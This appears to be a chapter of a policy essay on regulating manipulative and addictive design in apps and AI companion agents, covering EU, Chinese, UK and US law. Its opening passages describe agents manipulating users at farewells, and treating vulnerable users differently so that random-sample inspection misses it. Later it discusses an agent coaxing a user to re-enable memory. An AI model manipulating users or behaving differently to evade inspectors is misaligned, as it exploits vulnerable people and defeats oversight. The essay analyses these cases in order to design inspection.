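Inspectors could use the farewell study's method, because simulated users cost little to run. Flourish, a wellbeing app and the sixth in the study, made no attempt to keep the user in any of its 200 farewells. If its true rate of manipulation were 1.5%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 200, so an inspector could be fairly confident that the rate was lower. Flourish also shows that a provider can let people leave and still have a product to sell. Removing the product's warmth would cost a provider far more than letting people leave.

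Random sampling works less well if an agent treats some users differently, as the models did in Williams and Carroll's experiment. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and an agent manipulates them in half of their farewells but never anyone else. Among 200 ordinary simulated users, an inspector would expect two manipulative farewells and have a 13% chance of seeing none. If all 200 simulated users seemed lonely and distressed, she would expect about 100. She would also need to give these users a history of earlier conversations.

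The provider's documents may reveal more than any conversation. An authority could ask for the agent's standing instructions, the measures the company used to train it, and the results of tests comparing different versions. Evidence that engineers kept a farewell message because it added four minutes to the average session would be more useful than a thousand sampled conversations. "Iliad", Amazon's internal name for its Prime cancellation process, was useful to the FTC for the same reason.

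A regulator could also order an experiment. The provider would let a random 1% of its users leave without any hook, and report how many of them stayed on compared with everyone else. Luguri and Strahilevitz used this design, and it measures almost exactly the legal test of whether people took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The regulator would need only the totals, so nobody would have to read a conversation. The same experiment on warmth would show that people spend more time with an agent they like, which Ruth's provider would readily admit.

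## Does the right to switch off personalisation protect people?

Legislators can give every user the right to turn off part of a product without settling whether it manipulates people. Nobody has to prove deception, intent or harm. The European Union and China have given people this right over personalised feeds, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend it to features that encourage compulsive use. The right leaves the choice to users, but it does nothing for those who don't use it.

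### What Articles 27 and 38 require

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, except those run by small firms. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria its recommender systems use and why some count more than others. If it offers several versions of a recommender, it must let users choose one and change their choice at any time. Users must be able to reach this control directly and easily from the part of the screen where the ranked material appears.

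A platform could satisfy Article 27 with only one version of its recommender. But Article 38 requires the largest services to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, so Instagram needs one for its home page and another for its reels (short videos).

The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. A feed of the newest posts from accounts a user follows should count as non-profiled, because she chose the accounts herself. So should a feed of the most popular videos in her country, and TikTok has offered something close to this since 2023. But such a feed can still scroll endlessly and play each video automatically, and she may get hooked on the same videos as nearly everyone else.

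Neither article specifies which version a new user should get, so platforms can start everyone on the one based on profiling. The articles also don't specify what counts as an easily accessible control or how long a user's choice must last, and a Dutch court had to decide both.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025 over Facebook and Instagram. Both apps offered a feed without profiling, but Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta had hidden it behind a logo and that users who chose it lost direct access to features such as their messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section.

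On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in a procedure fast-tracked because a Dutch election was weeks away. The court held that users who move between sections of an app have not deliberately chosen to return to profiling. It found that making them choose again each time causes what it called "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the ruling as treating a setting that doesn't persist as a dark pattern.

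The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices permanent and the other feed easy to find. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order covered only users in the Netherlands, and the penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta's revenue exceeds that maximum in well under an hour.

Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. An appeal court gave it more time, according to EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit* (2025). Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and too late for the election. Some 4% of users still had the old version in mid-March.

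Meta also appealed, but the day before the hearing it dropped every objection except procedural ones, such as whether the case had been urgent. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, it may bring back the old design for Dutch users. Fabbri notes that the European Commission, the main enforcer, has issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3), so a small campaign group in one country has done more than the Commission to settle what the right means in practice.

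### China's off switch

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. Providers must offer users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendation off, with immediate effect. They must also let users select or delete the personal labels used for recommendations.

The Chinese right is broader than the European one. It isn't limited to platforms with at least 45 million users, and its definition of algorithmic recommendation includes systems that generate content as well as systems that rank it, so a regulator could try to apply it to a chatbot. The same rules forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. But they don't require personalisation to be off by default, and the big Chinese apps generally put the switch several screens deep in their settings. Europe's experience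 with Meta suggests that requiring a "convenient" switch has little effect until someone enforces the requirement.

The power to delete labels could be useful with an agent. If Ruth's provider had stored a note that she was lonely, or that she bought more when she was sad, she could delete it and keep the note about her bread. With an all-or-nothing switch, she would have to give up both.

### What happens when the profiled feed goes away

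*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest published experiment on switching off personalisation, run with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, a random half of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users got a chronological feed, while the others kept the usual algorithm.

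People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram, and they spent some of the time saved on other apps. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content but more than two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, because the algorithm had been limiting it. Their political attitudes, political knowledge and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

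Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, questioned how typical the comparison was, because Meta introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary algorithmic feed. A chronological feed might have compared better in a normal month. This criticism matters less for the time people spent, which is the result closest to Dana's problem.

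A later experiment on X suggests that switching off personalisation may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on several political questions became more conservative. Users who moved the other way showed no comparable change. One reason seems to be that the algorithm had led people to follow activist accounts, which they kept following after moving to the chronological feed.

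If agents work in a similar way, Ruth could turn off personalisation tomorrow and most of the effects of a year of it would remain. She would still be out of the habit of ringing her sister and would still believe her sister was in the wrong.

Personalisation also affects what people buy. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, removed personal data from the product recommendations shown to a random group of customers on a large Chinese shopping site. Clicks on the recommended products fell by about three quarters and purchases by about four fifths. Presumably some of the lost purchases were impulse buys that a customer like Ruth would be better off without, and others were things she would have been pleased to find.

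The researchers switched people's feeds in all of these experiments, so none of them shows what happens when people can choose for themselves. Participants might have preferred the feed they lost. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, but they did not rate its political tweets higher.

Little public evidence shows how many people use the European option. In August 2025, two years after the duty began to apply to the largest platforms, the Commission was still inviting bids for research into, among other things, how often users switch to a feed without profiling. When the X experiment began, about three quarters of participants were already using the algorithmic feed, even though X displays the two feeds side by side. The other quarter used the chronological feed, but X users who join an experiment may not be typical, and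 few apps make the alternative so visible.

### Why the default decides most outcomes

People tend to keep whatever setting they are given. They may not know they can change it, may mean to do so later, or may take the default as a recommendation. In a study of an American company's pension plan, Madrian and Shea (2001) found that 86% of new employees took part when the company enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% of employees hired earlier, who had to sign up. The plan's terms were otherwise the same.

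Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 700 like autoplay and 300 would rather not have it. Suppose also that one user in twenty ever changes a setting they dislike.

- If autoplay starts on, 15 of the 300 turn it off and 285 are stuck with it.
- If autoplay starts off, 35 of the 700 turn it on and 665 go without it.

Turning autoplay off by default leaves more people with the wrong setting. It is still the better rule if being stuck with autoplay is more than about 2.3 times as bad for a user as going without it (665 divided by 285). That seems likely, since a user stuck with autoplay loses an hour of sleep, while a user without it only has to tap the play button. On by default would be better for a feature that most people value highly and few people regret.

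The company's interests also affect whether users keep a default. If a feature makes money, the company will hide the switch when the feature starts on and advertise it when the feature starts off. Since 2010, American banks have needed a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday card payments. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how banks campaigned to get that consent, and how the customers who overdrew most were among the most likely to give it. If a companion app started with its warmth turned off, the company would have a strong reason to offer to turn it on, and Ruth would accept.

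A third possibility is to make everyone choose. For years, iPhone users could limit advertisers' tracking through a setting, but most left it unchanged. In 2021 Apple began requiring each app to ask users before tracking them, and most refused. Apple wrote the question and made both answers equally easy to select, which an app that makes its money from tracking would not have done.

### Article 17 and the off switch

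Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the off switch beyond profiling. According to *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the draft, the provision would cover autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, and AI interactions that simulate a human relationship to encourage people to keep interacting.

Companies would have to let adults turn these features off, but could leave them on by default. Failing to provide this option would be automatically unfair in law, because the draft treats any breach of its digital chapter that way, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. An authority would not need to show that the missing option had changed anyone's behaviour. The article would also give the Commission delegated powers, as Sibony and colleagues note, so it could respond to new features without a new law.

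The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features for everyone by default, but rejected this in its impact assessment, partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. Michael McGrath, the Consumer Protection Commissioner, presented the proposal as giving consumers "more choice and control" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026).

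The public seems to have wanted something stronger. 72% of respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted new binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. Domínguez de Olazábal adds that 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted companies to ask before turning such features on. But people who answer EU consultations are not a random sample, so these figures are better evidence of how strongly interested people feel than of what the average user of a language app thinks.

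Some evidence supports Domínguez de Olazábal's comparison with cookie banners. EU law gave people a right to refuse tracking but let each website's operator design the consent request. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that removing the refusal button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, but website operators had evidently reached the same conclusion, since few of the banners the researchers examined met even minimal legal requirements.

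Users could face dozens of off switches if each addictive feature had its own. Instagram and TikTok each have at least 40 potentially addictive design elements, according to a study reported by AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour. Forty separate switches would be useless to nearly everybody. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) calls for one visible control instead, with the features off until a user explicitly chooses them. A single control seems worth adopting whether the features are on or off by default, because it saves effort for people who don't want them and still lets others use them.

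The Commission's defence, that many adults enjoy these features, is stronger than its critics allow. Someone whose streak helps her practise Spanish every morning is getting what she wants, and Omar, who stops after two hours, has no reason to look for a setting. But the defence supports leaving a feature on by default only if most of its users would keep it if asked. A company could ask a random sample of users, and the law could set the default for each feature according to their answers. The default might then be on for language-learning streaks and off for video autoplay.

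EU officials have also taken a stricter line under existing law. In February 2026 the Commission said in a preliminary finding against TikTok that infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode", and suggested that TikTok change the basic design of its app. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, puts the possible fine at 6% of the turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion on sales of $186 billion, the most ByteDance had reportedly hoped for. TikTok called the findings categorically false. The Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Meta in July, this time mentioning highly personalised recommendations.

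A feature could therefore be a serious risk under one EU law and a permitted default under another. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence against charges of manipulation, and wants the text to rule this out. That amendment would be sensible, because people on autopilot are among the least likely to open a settings menu.

### When is a design addictive?

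*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies the KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act proposals as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions. In Stanciuc's paraphrase, the Digital Fairness Act's test is whether a feature is designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or can reasonably be foreseen to do so. The KIDS Act uses the concept to protect minors and, for chatbots, adds a separate test of whether a simulated relationship is likely to create emotional dependence.

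Because this definition includes the words "reasonably foreseen", an authority would not need evidence of intent, such as an email in which an engineer proposed to hook people. It could point to the company's own usage figures, or to published trials such as Kirk's, and argue that the company should have known. This avoids the difficulty of proving purpose that arises under the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

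ITIF (2026), from the think tank that employs Ambrose, attacked the definition the day after the proposal appeared. It argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use might cover books and television. *Addictive online design* (2026), from the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, gives some support to the last point, because it describes such design as aiming to captivate attention and maximise engagement, which thriller writers also aim to do.

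ITIF is right that the word "addictive" suggests a diagnosis nobody can make, but a legislator doesn't need one. Governments regulated casinos long before psychiatrists listed pathological gambling as a disorder in 1980, and Allcott's estimate of overuse did not depend on anyone being ill. The weaker word in the definition is "excessive", because it leaves open whose standard applies. If the standard is the user's own plan, Dana's last two hours are excessive and a novelist's ten-hour day with an agent is not. If the standard is an official's view of healthy use, the definition introduces hard paternalism without justification.

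A loose definition of an addictive feature does less damage when the law only requires a way to switch the feature off. If a court wrongly classed an e-book reader's "next chapter" button as addictive, its maker would have to add a setting that few people would touch. Under a ban, the maker would have to remove the button. Legislators would need a tighter definition to require that such features be off by default, and a tighter one still to ban them.

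### Four versions of a non-profiled agent

Article 38 is one of the duties that come with ChatGPT's designation as a search engine. A search function profiles a user when it chooses her results using what it remembers about her. Whether a chatbot's ordinary answers are also "recommendations" is as unclear as the rest of ChatGPT's classification. Ruth's provider may be far too small for Article 38, but a legislator could extend the duty to every agent. Someone would then have to define an agent without profiling, and how much Ruth would lose depends greatly on the definition.

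The simplest unpersonalised agent has no memory. ChatGPT has let users turn off its memory since 2024, so the feature can be removed. Ruth would have to tell her agent every week which bread she likes, what size she wears and what she can afford. If that took ten minutes, she would spend nearly nine hours a year on it, and she would lose the pleasure of talking to something that remembers her. She would get little in return, because in the trials by Kirk and by Ibrahim, memory made little difference to attachment, and flattery had its effects without memory. Once she had typed a paragraph about the quarrel, the agent would have enough information to take her side again.

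A second version keeps what Ruth has told it to remember but draws no conclusions about her. It would still follow her instruction to reorder rye bread, but it would not guess that she would like a green coat, because that is profiling. This version comes closest to the wording of Article 38. Her agent would no longer pick out clothes and gadgets for her, and she might spend less. She would also have some protection against a provider that had noted when she was lonely and easy to persuade.

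Even without a stored label, a language model can infer that somebody is lonely from the current message, or from a remembered fact such as "sister hasn't rung since March". An inspector could check part of the promise by setting up two simulated users, giving one a year of unhappy conversations and the other none, switching profiling off for both, and putting the same 200 questions to each. If the answers differed by more than chance, the provider would still be using the history. But the test wouldn't show what an agent infers during one long evening of conversation.

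Article 38 would not cover the warmth of an agent that is equally affectionate to everybody, because such an agent profiles nobody. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act might cover it, if the agent's friendliness counts as simulating a relationship to prolong use. A neutral tone would take away the company Ruth comes for, and she would probably turn the warmth back on the same evening. It also would not necessarily improve her judgment. In Cheng's experiments, a warmer tone made no difference to how people judged a dispute, and an agent with a neutral tone can still tell her that her sister was in the wrong.

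In the last version, the agent keeps its memory and manner, but the provider stops using how long Ruth spends with it, how often she returns and how she rates it to make it more appealing. Ruth would hardly notice. Her agent might let some conversations end sooner and fit her tastes a little less closely. Of the four versions, this one takes the least away from her and deals most directly with Mill's worry about people who profit by stimulating others' inclinations.

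However, it doesn't work well as a personal right. Providers usually train one model on feedback from many people, so if Ruth withheld her five-star rating, she would still get the model trained on everyone else's ratings. A switch could stop a provider from tuning an agent to her individually. To remove the engagement target from the shared model, a law would have to bind the provider for all its users at once, or make it build a second model without that target and let people choose between them. An inspector would then check training records rather than Ruth's settings.

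An off switch works better for narrower features. Dana could use one in the morning to stop her agent from raising a new topic after she says goodnight. Omar would lose nothing, and Dana would lose only the part of the conversation she regrets.

The choice to switch off personalisation would also have to remain in force in later conversations. Meta's apps cancelled users' choices when they changed screens, but an agent could prompt Ruth to reverse hers by remarking that it could help her much more if it were allowed to remember her. The Digital Fairness Act's blacklist covers repeated requests to reverse a decision, though a single well-timed remark may be enough to change her mind. And if Ruth said "you know which bread I like", the agent might treat that as permission to turn its memory on. A simple safeguard would be to let users turn these features off by asking the agent, but turn them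 back on only through a settings page, so that the agent could never treat a remark like Ruth's as consent.

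## Can design rules for children be extended to adults?

An off switch lets the company decide how a product behaves until the user changes the setting. Several governments have taken that decision away from companies for children, through age-appropriate design codes that require protective settings by default and make companies look for risks before launch. The codes stop protecting people at 18, although a lonely 60-year-old may find a companion agent as hard to resist as a lonely 17-year-old does.

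### How the UK Children's Code works

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote its Children's Code under the Data Protection Act 2018 and has expected companies to follow it since September 2021. The code covers apps, games, social networks and other online services that under-18s are likely to use, including services built for adults.

The first of its fifteen standards requires companies to treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration when they design a service. This wording comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Companies may still pursue profit, but the ICO thinks a commercial interest will rarely outweigh a child's right to privacy.

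The other standards are more concrete. Privacy settings must be high by default, and profiling and location tracking must be off, unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default. Companies may not nudge children into handing over unnecessary data or weakening their privacy settings. Nudges to keep playing fall under a separate standard, which forbids using children's data in ways known to harm them. For example, a game should not use a child's data to offer personalised advantages in return for longer play.

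The company must also write an impact assessment before launch, describing what data the service will use, the risks to children of different ages, and how it will reduce those risks. For example, a company planning a homework chatbot with a memory would have to consider what could go wrong if a nine-year-old told it family secrets.

Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself, but a company that ignores it will struggle to show that it has obeyed data protection law. The maximum fine for breaking that law is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the code is based on data protection law, it deals with harm that comes from the use of personal data, and offers much less protection against a chatbot that flatters every child in the same way.

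### What companies changed

In the months before the 2021 deadline, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s, Instagram made new accounts private for under-16s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024, including 42 in 2021.

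That peak suggests that the code had an effect, but companies were also preparing for EU legislation and facing angry politicians in the United States. A count of announcements also gives a new help page the same weight as a new default for millions of children, and it doesn't measure whether a feature works. In 2025 the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several research and campaign groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. They judged 64% to be ineffective or no longer available, a finding Meta disputed.

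The ICO has fined few companies over children's data. It fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023, but for conduct that ended before the code applied. In February 2026 it fined Reddit about £14.5 million and the owner of the image site Imgur about £250,000, mainly because they had used young children's data without checking ages properly. Imgur had already blocked all British users, including adults.

The ICO's most relevant case for AI agents concerned My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat in 2023. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to children, and threatened to stop it from offering the chatbot. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a penalty. A regulator could therefore act against a chatbot without proving that it had harmed anyone. However, Snap satisfied the ICO largely by documenting its risks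 and safeguards more thoroughly, and nobody has shown that children were better off as a result.

### NetChoice v Bonta

California's legislature unanimously passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. The Act lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a company $250 million. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect, and a federal judge blocked it in 2023.

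The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has ruled on the case twice since then. In 2024 it kept the block on impact assessments, which required companies to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment's free speech protections. The second ruling, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), lifted most of what remained of the injunction but left it in place for the Act's limits on data use and dark patterns.

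The judges found those limits too vague because they depended on what was "materially detrimental" to a child or in children's "best interests". California's lawyers gave sexual exploitation as an example of material detriment, but the judges thought that was an easy case and that sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings were harder. They accepted that family courts can apply a best-interests test, but a family judge considers one child and a full record of their circumstances. A company would have to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use its service.

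California therefore cannot, for now, enforce two central parts of the British model, the requirements to assess services before launch and to keep profiling off by default. The profiling rule may be easy to restore. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, from EPIC, a privacy group that supports the Act, points out that "best interests" appears only in the exceptions, so the legislature could delete the phrase and keep the rules.

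*Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (Pozza, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the Act's other provisions, including high-privacy defaults and age estimation, took effect on 3 April 2026. The court has not declared these provisions constitutional. NetChoice had challenged them in all their possible uses at once, so it had to show that the unlawful uses substantially outweighed the lawful ones, including uses on ride-hailing and ticketing apps, and it hadn't gathered that evidence. A single company could still win a case about its own service.

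### The free-speech arguments and the other states

Industry groups argue that a duty to protect children from harm soon becomes a duty to remove lawful speech. NetChoice said the assessment rule would have made companies "roving censors" and restricted what people of all ages could read. Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Challenge to Maryland’s “Kid Code” Survives Motion to Dismiss*, calls California's code a "segregate-and-suppress law" because it makes companies sort users by age and then withhold things from some of them.

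California replies that it is regulating what companies do with children's data, whatever their services publish. The distinction has support from some of the Act's critics. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* welcomed the 2024 ruling against the assessments but also its acceptance that ordinary privacy protections often raise no constitutional problem. (Whether a chatbot's own answers count as protected speech is a separate dispute.)

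Other states have written their codes to avoid these problems, with some success so far. Maryland's code has applied since October 2024. A judge let NetChoice's challenge proceed in November 2025, but as of July 2026 no court had blocked the code, according to ungovr's *Maryland*. Nebraska's code took effect in January 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy* (2026) explains that Nebraska's code at first covered only companies that earned at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, but legislators removed that condition in July. Vermont's code starts in January 2027. According to EPIC, the Nebraska and Vermont codes avoid the terms that got parts of California's code blocked.

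New York and California also have narrower laws against "addictive feeds", meaning feeds that select posts using data about the user. Companies may not show them to minors without a parent's consent. California's law, which applies in full from January 2027, also lets parents block access at night and during school hours, according to JD Supra's *California*. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of it, reasoning that it applied to personalised feeds regardless of their content. Johnson, who filed a brief in support of California's design code, sees the two cases as a guide for other legislators (*The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, 2026). On this evidence, American courts accept rules about mechanisms more readily than rules about well-being. That would make Ruth's agent harder to regulate, because it has few feed-like mechanisms.

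### Banning access

A design code changes a service for children, while an access ban keeps them off it. Australia has required large social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts since 10 December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Parents can't consent to an exception. The UK has announced a ban for under-16s too.

In January 2026 the Australian government reported that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many children must have had several, and some accounts were probably dormant. By August, LaCasse reports, the country's online safety regulator had identified fairly easy workarounds that teenagers were using. The first year shows that a government can make platforms close accounts, but not yet that it can keep teenagers off social media or that they are happier without it. Children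 can also still watch some services without logging in, but then they lose the protective settings of a teenager's account.

The European Commission's KIDS Act proposal combines bans with design rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, sets out the age tiers:

| Age | What the proposal would allow |
|---|---|
| 3 to 12 | No social media, only child-friendly video through a parent's controls, for an hour a day |
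| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a parent manages, with few contacts and an hour a day |
| 15 to 17 | An account of their own, with the design rules for minors |

Nobody under 18 would get infinite scroll, reward tricks, night-time notifications, profiled feeds or messages from strangers. The largest platforms would have to submit compliance plans and put each new product or service before an independent auditor, and the Commission could order changes based on the auditor's report. It would also have to finish its investigations within 90 days. (The proposal's duties for chatbots are part of the first wave of AI companion laws.)

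The one-hour daily limit is a good example of a rule that would not work for adults. It gives children no choice because a parent is supposed to choose for them, and few adults would let a relative do the same.

### Checking who is a child

All these rules require some way to tell a child from an adult. A website can ask for a date of birth at no cost, but this stops very few children. More reliable forms of age assurance include checking an identity document, estimating the user's age from a photograph of their face, and inferring it from their behaviour.

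Face estimates are quick but imprecise. In 2024 the US standards institute NIST tested six algorithms, the best of which was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photographs. If its errors follow a bell curve and lean in neither direction, a 3.1-year average implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 years, which gives these results:

| Real age | Misclassified if the system requires an estimate of 18 | Misclassified if it requires 25 |
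|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% pass as adults | 1% pass as adults |
| 20 | 30% fail | 90% fail |
| 30 | 0.1% fail | 10% fail |

A higher threshold catches nearly all the children but also fails most young adults, who must then prove their age another way, usually with a document. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed a supplier's files and might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal against an age decision. The lobby group CCIA Europe, quoted by LaCasse, warns that the KIDS Act would create "an attractive target for cybercriminals". To reduce that risk, the EU is building an app that lets people prove they are old enough without telling the platform who they are.

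Companies can also estimate age in the background from data they already hold, but this means profiling the people the rules are meant to protect from profiling. Ruth's agent, for example, could easily infer from her worries about her boiler that she is probably an adult.

Under both the British and the Californian codes, a company that doesn't want to estimate ages may give everyone the children's privacy protections. The Ninth Circuit told the lower court to consider this option, because it weakens the claim that the Californian Act forces companies to investigate their users. It is also the simplest way a children's rule already reaches adults. Companies will use it when protecting everyone costs less than checking ages. That may be the case for private-by-default profiles, but it is unlikely for a companion app whose adult customers pay for the features that the children's version removes.

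### Why eighteen?

Mill excluded children from his defence of liberty because they were not yet capable of judging for themselves. Psychologists have since tried to measure when that ability develops. Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Performance on reasoning and memory tasks reached adult levels at around 16, but traits such as impulse control and resistance to peer pressure kept maturing past 18, with no marked change at that age.

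A fixed age line between children and adults is still useful because a shopkeeper can apply it without assessing anyone's maturity. A government that judged competence case by case would insult many people and make many mistakes. But lawmakers already move the line when they have a reason to. In Britain, for example, the lower stake limit on online slots applies until a player turns 25.

Age also matters more for some rules than for others. A legislator who wants to keep a person off a service for her own good has to argue that she can't be trusted to choose, and that argument is far stronger for a ten-year-old than for an adult. A duty to test a product before selling it, like the one on drug makers that Dworkin mentioned, doesn't override anyone's choice, so a legislator can justify it without claiming anything about the user's maturity. Defaults fall in between, because an adult who dislikes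 one can change it.

### Loneliness, debt and grief

A calm 17-year-old may judge an offer better than a man of 50 whose wife died last month. Consumer law has traditionally identified vulnerable people by characteristics such as age or education, which the OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* calls the class-based approach. Situational vulnerability depends on what is happening to someone. Grief may make the widower want a chatbot that imitates his wife, and debt may make a tenant accept a bad loan. Both may be careful consumers again a year later.

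Under Article 5(3) of the EU's current directive, authorities judge a practice by its effect on the average member of an identifiable vulnerable group if the trader could foresee that it would distort only that group's choices. That person may be much easier to mislead than the average consumer. The article lists mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability.

The Digital Fairness Act proposal would change the factors that help decide which consumers count as vulnerable, replacing "infirmity" with "disability" and adding circumstances grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog traces the wording on circumstances to the old directive's rules on aggressive selling, which already bar traders from exploiting circumstances such as a bereavement that a funeral salesman knows about.

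This could be an improvement, because the current article doesn't mention circumstances. But some lawyers already interpret the current article broadly. *Definition of a particularly vulnerable consumer under Directive 2005/29/EC*, a study of European and Czech case law, discusses language barriers, poor digital skills and acute distress as possible sources of vulnerability. If courts treat the new wording as the only basis for considering such circumstances, people in milder difficulty could lose protection they might have had.

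Domínguez de Olazábal makes the criticism in a heading that reads "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". The criticism is strong in Ruth's case, because loneliness has weakened her position more than her judgment. It has left her with fewer alternatives, so she values agreeable company more and her provider has more power over her.

A lower bar could cover almost everyone, since most people are tired, worried or lonely at some point in a month. Transformative Private Law observes that the term "vulnerable" risks losing its sharpness if everyone is potentially vulnerable. Traders also have to know whom a rule covers. CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank with close ties to industry, argues that new rules based on categories of vulnerability would duplicate existing protections for sensitive data and create legal uncertainty.

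Legislators could instead expect less of the average consumer. BEUC wants the term redefined, and the EU's Court of Justice has moved slightly in that direction. In a 2024 case about an Italian bank that offered insurance alongside personal loans, the court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. Under the proposal that DSA Observatory describes, a trader who exploited people's digital vulnerability would breach professional diligence. An authority could then examine how Ruth's provider used its knowledge of her, without first deciding whether she was vulnerable enough to qualify for protection.

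### Knowing that someone is weak

The information a provider would need to protect grieving or indebted people would also help it sell to them, as a list of dependent users would. Micklitz (2023) argues in *Digital and Financial Vulnerability in Payment Services* that software which uncovers people's insecurities and fears can make them vulnerable. In 2017 *The Australian* published a leaked Facebook document that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook said it had never let advertisers target people by their emotional state, but the document shows how easily research on distress can reach a sales team.

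The Digital Fairness Act proposal deals with part of this. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that rely on profiling and are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Article 12 would restrict profiled advertising to minors and the use of sensitive data, such as health data, to target anyone. Neither article would require traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable, which protects privacy but also gives them a reason to avoid finding out.

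If Ruth had told her provider's agent that she was lonely, the provider could hardly claim not to know. It could still argue that loneliness doesn't meet the draft's test of vulnerability, and that recommending a coat in conversation isn't personalised pricing. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability, but Article 12 doesn't contain one.

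Protecting everyone may be the safest way to protect vulnerable people, because nobody then has to identify them. *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026), from the American digital rights group EFF, argues that many online harms to children come from the collection and exploitation of data, so limiting profiling for all users would protect children without checking anyone's age. In Ruth's case, the rule might let an agent use what she says about her sadness to answer her, but forbid its provider from ever using it to sell her anything or prolong a conversation. The provider's engineers would need to keep those uses separate, and an inspector could check whether they had.

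### A code for adults

An adult code could begin with the features users would miss least. Notifications at night, streaks and attempts to reopen a finished conversation could all be off by default, and Ruth could turn them on. An inspector could check most of these defaults by opening a new account and ending a few test conversations. The code would also need a broader version of the children's rule against nudging users to weaken their privacy. Otherwise the provider would press Ruth to turn the features back on, as American banks pressed customers to opt in to overdrafts. These defaults would leave her agent as warm and agreeable as before.

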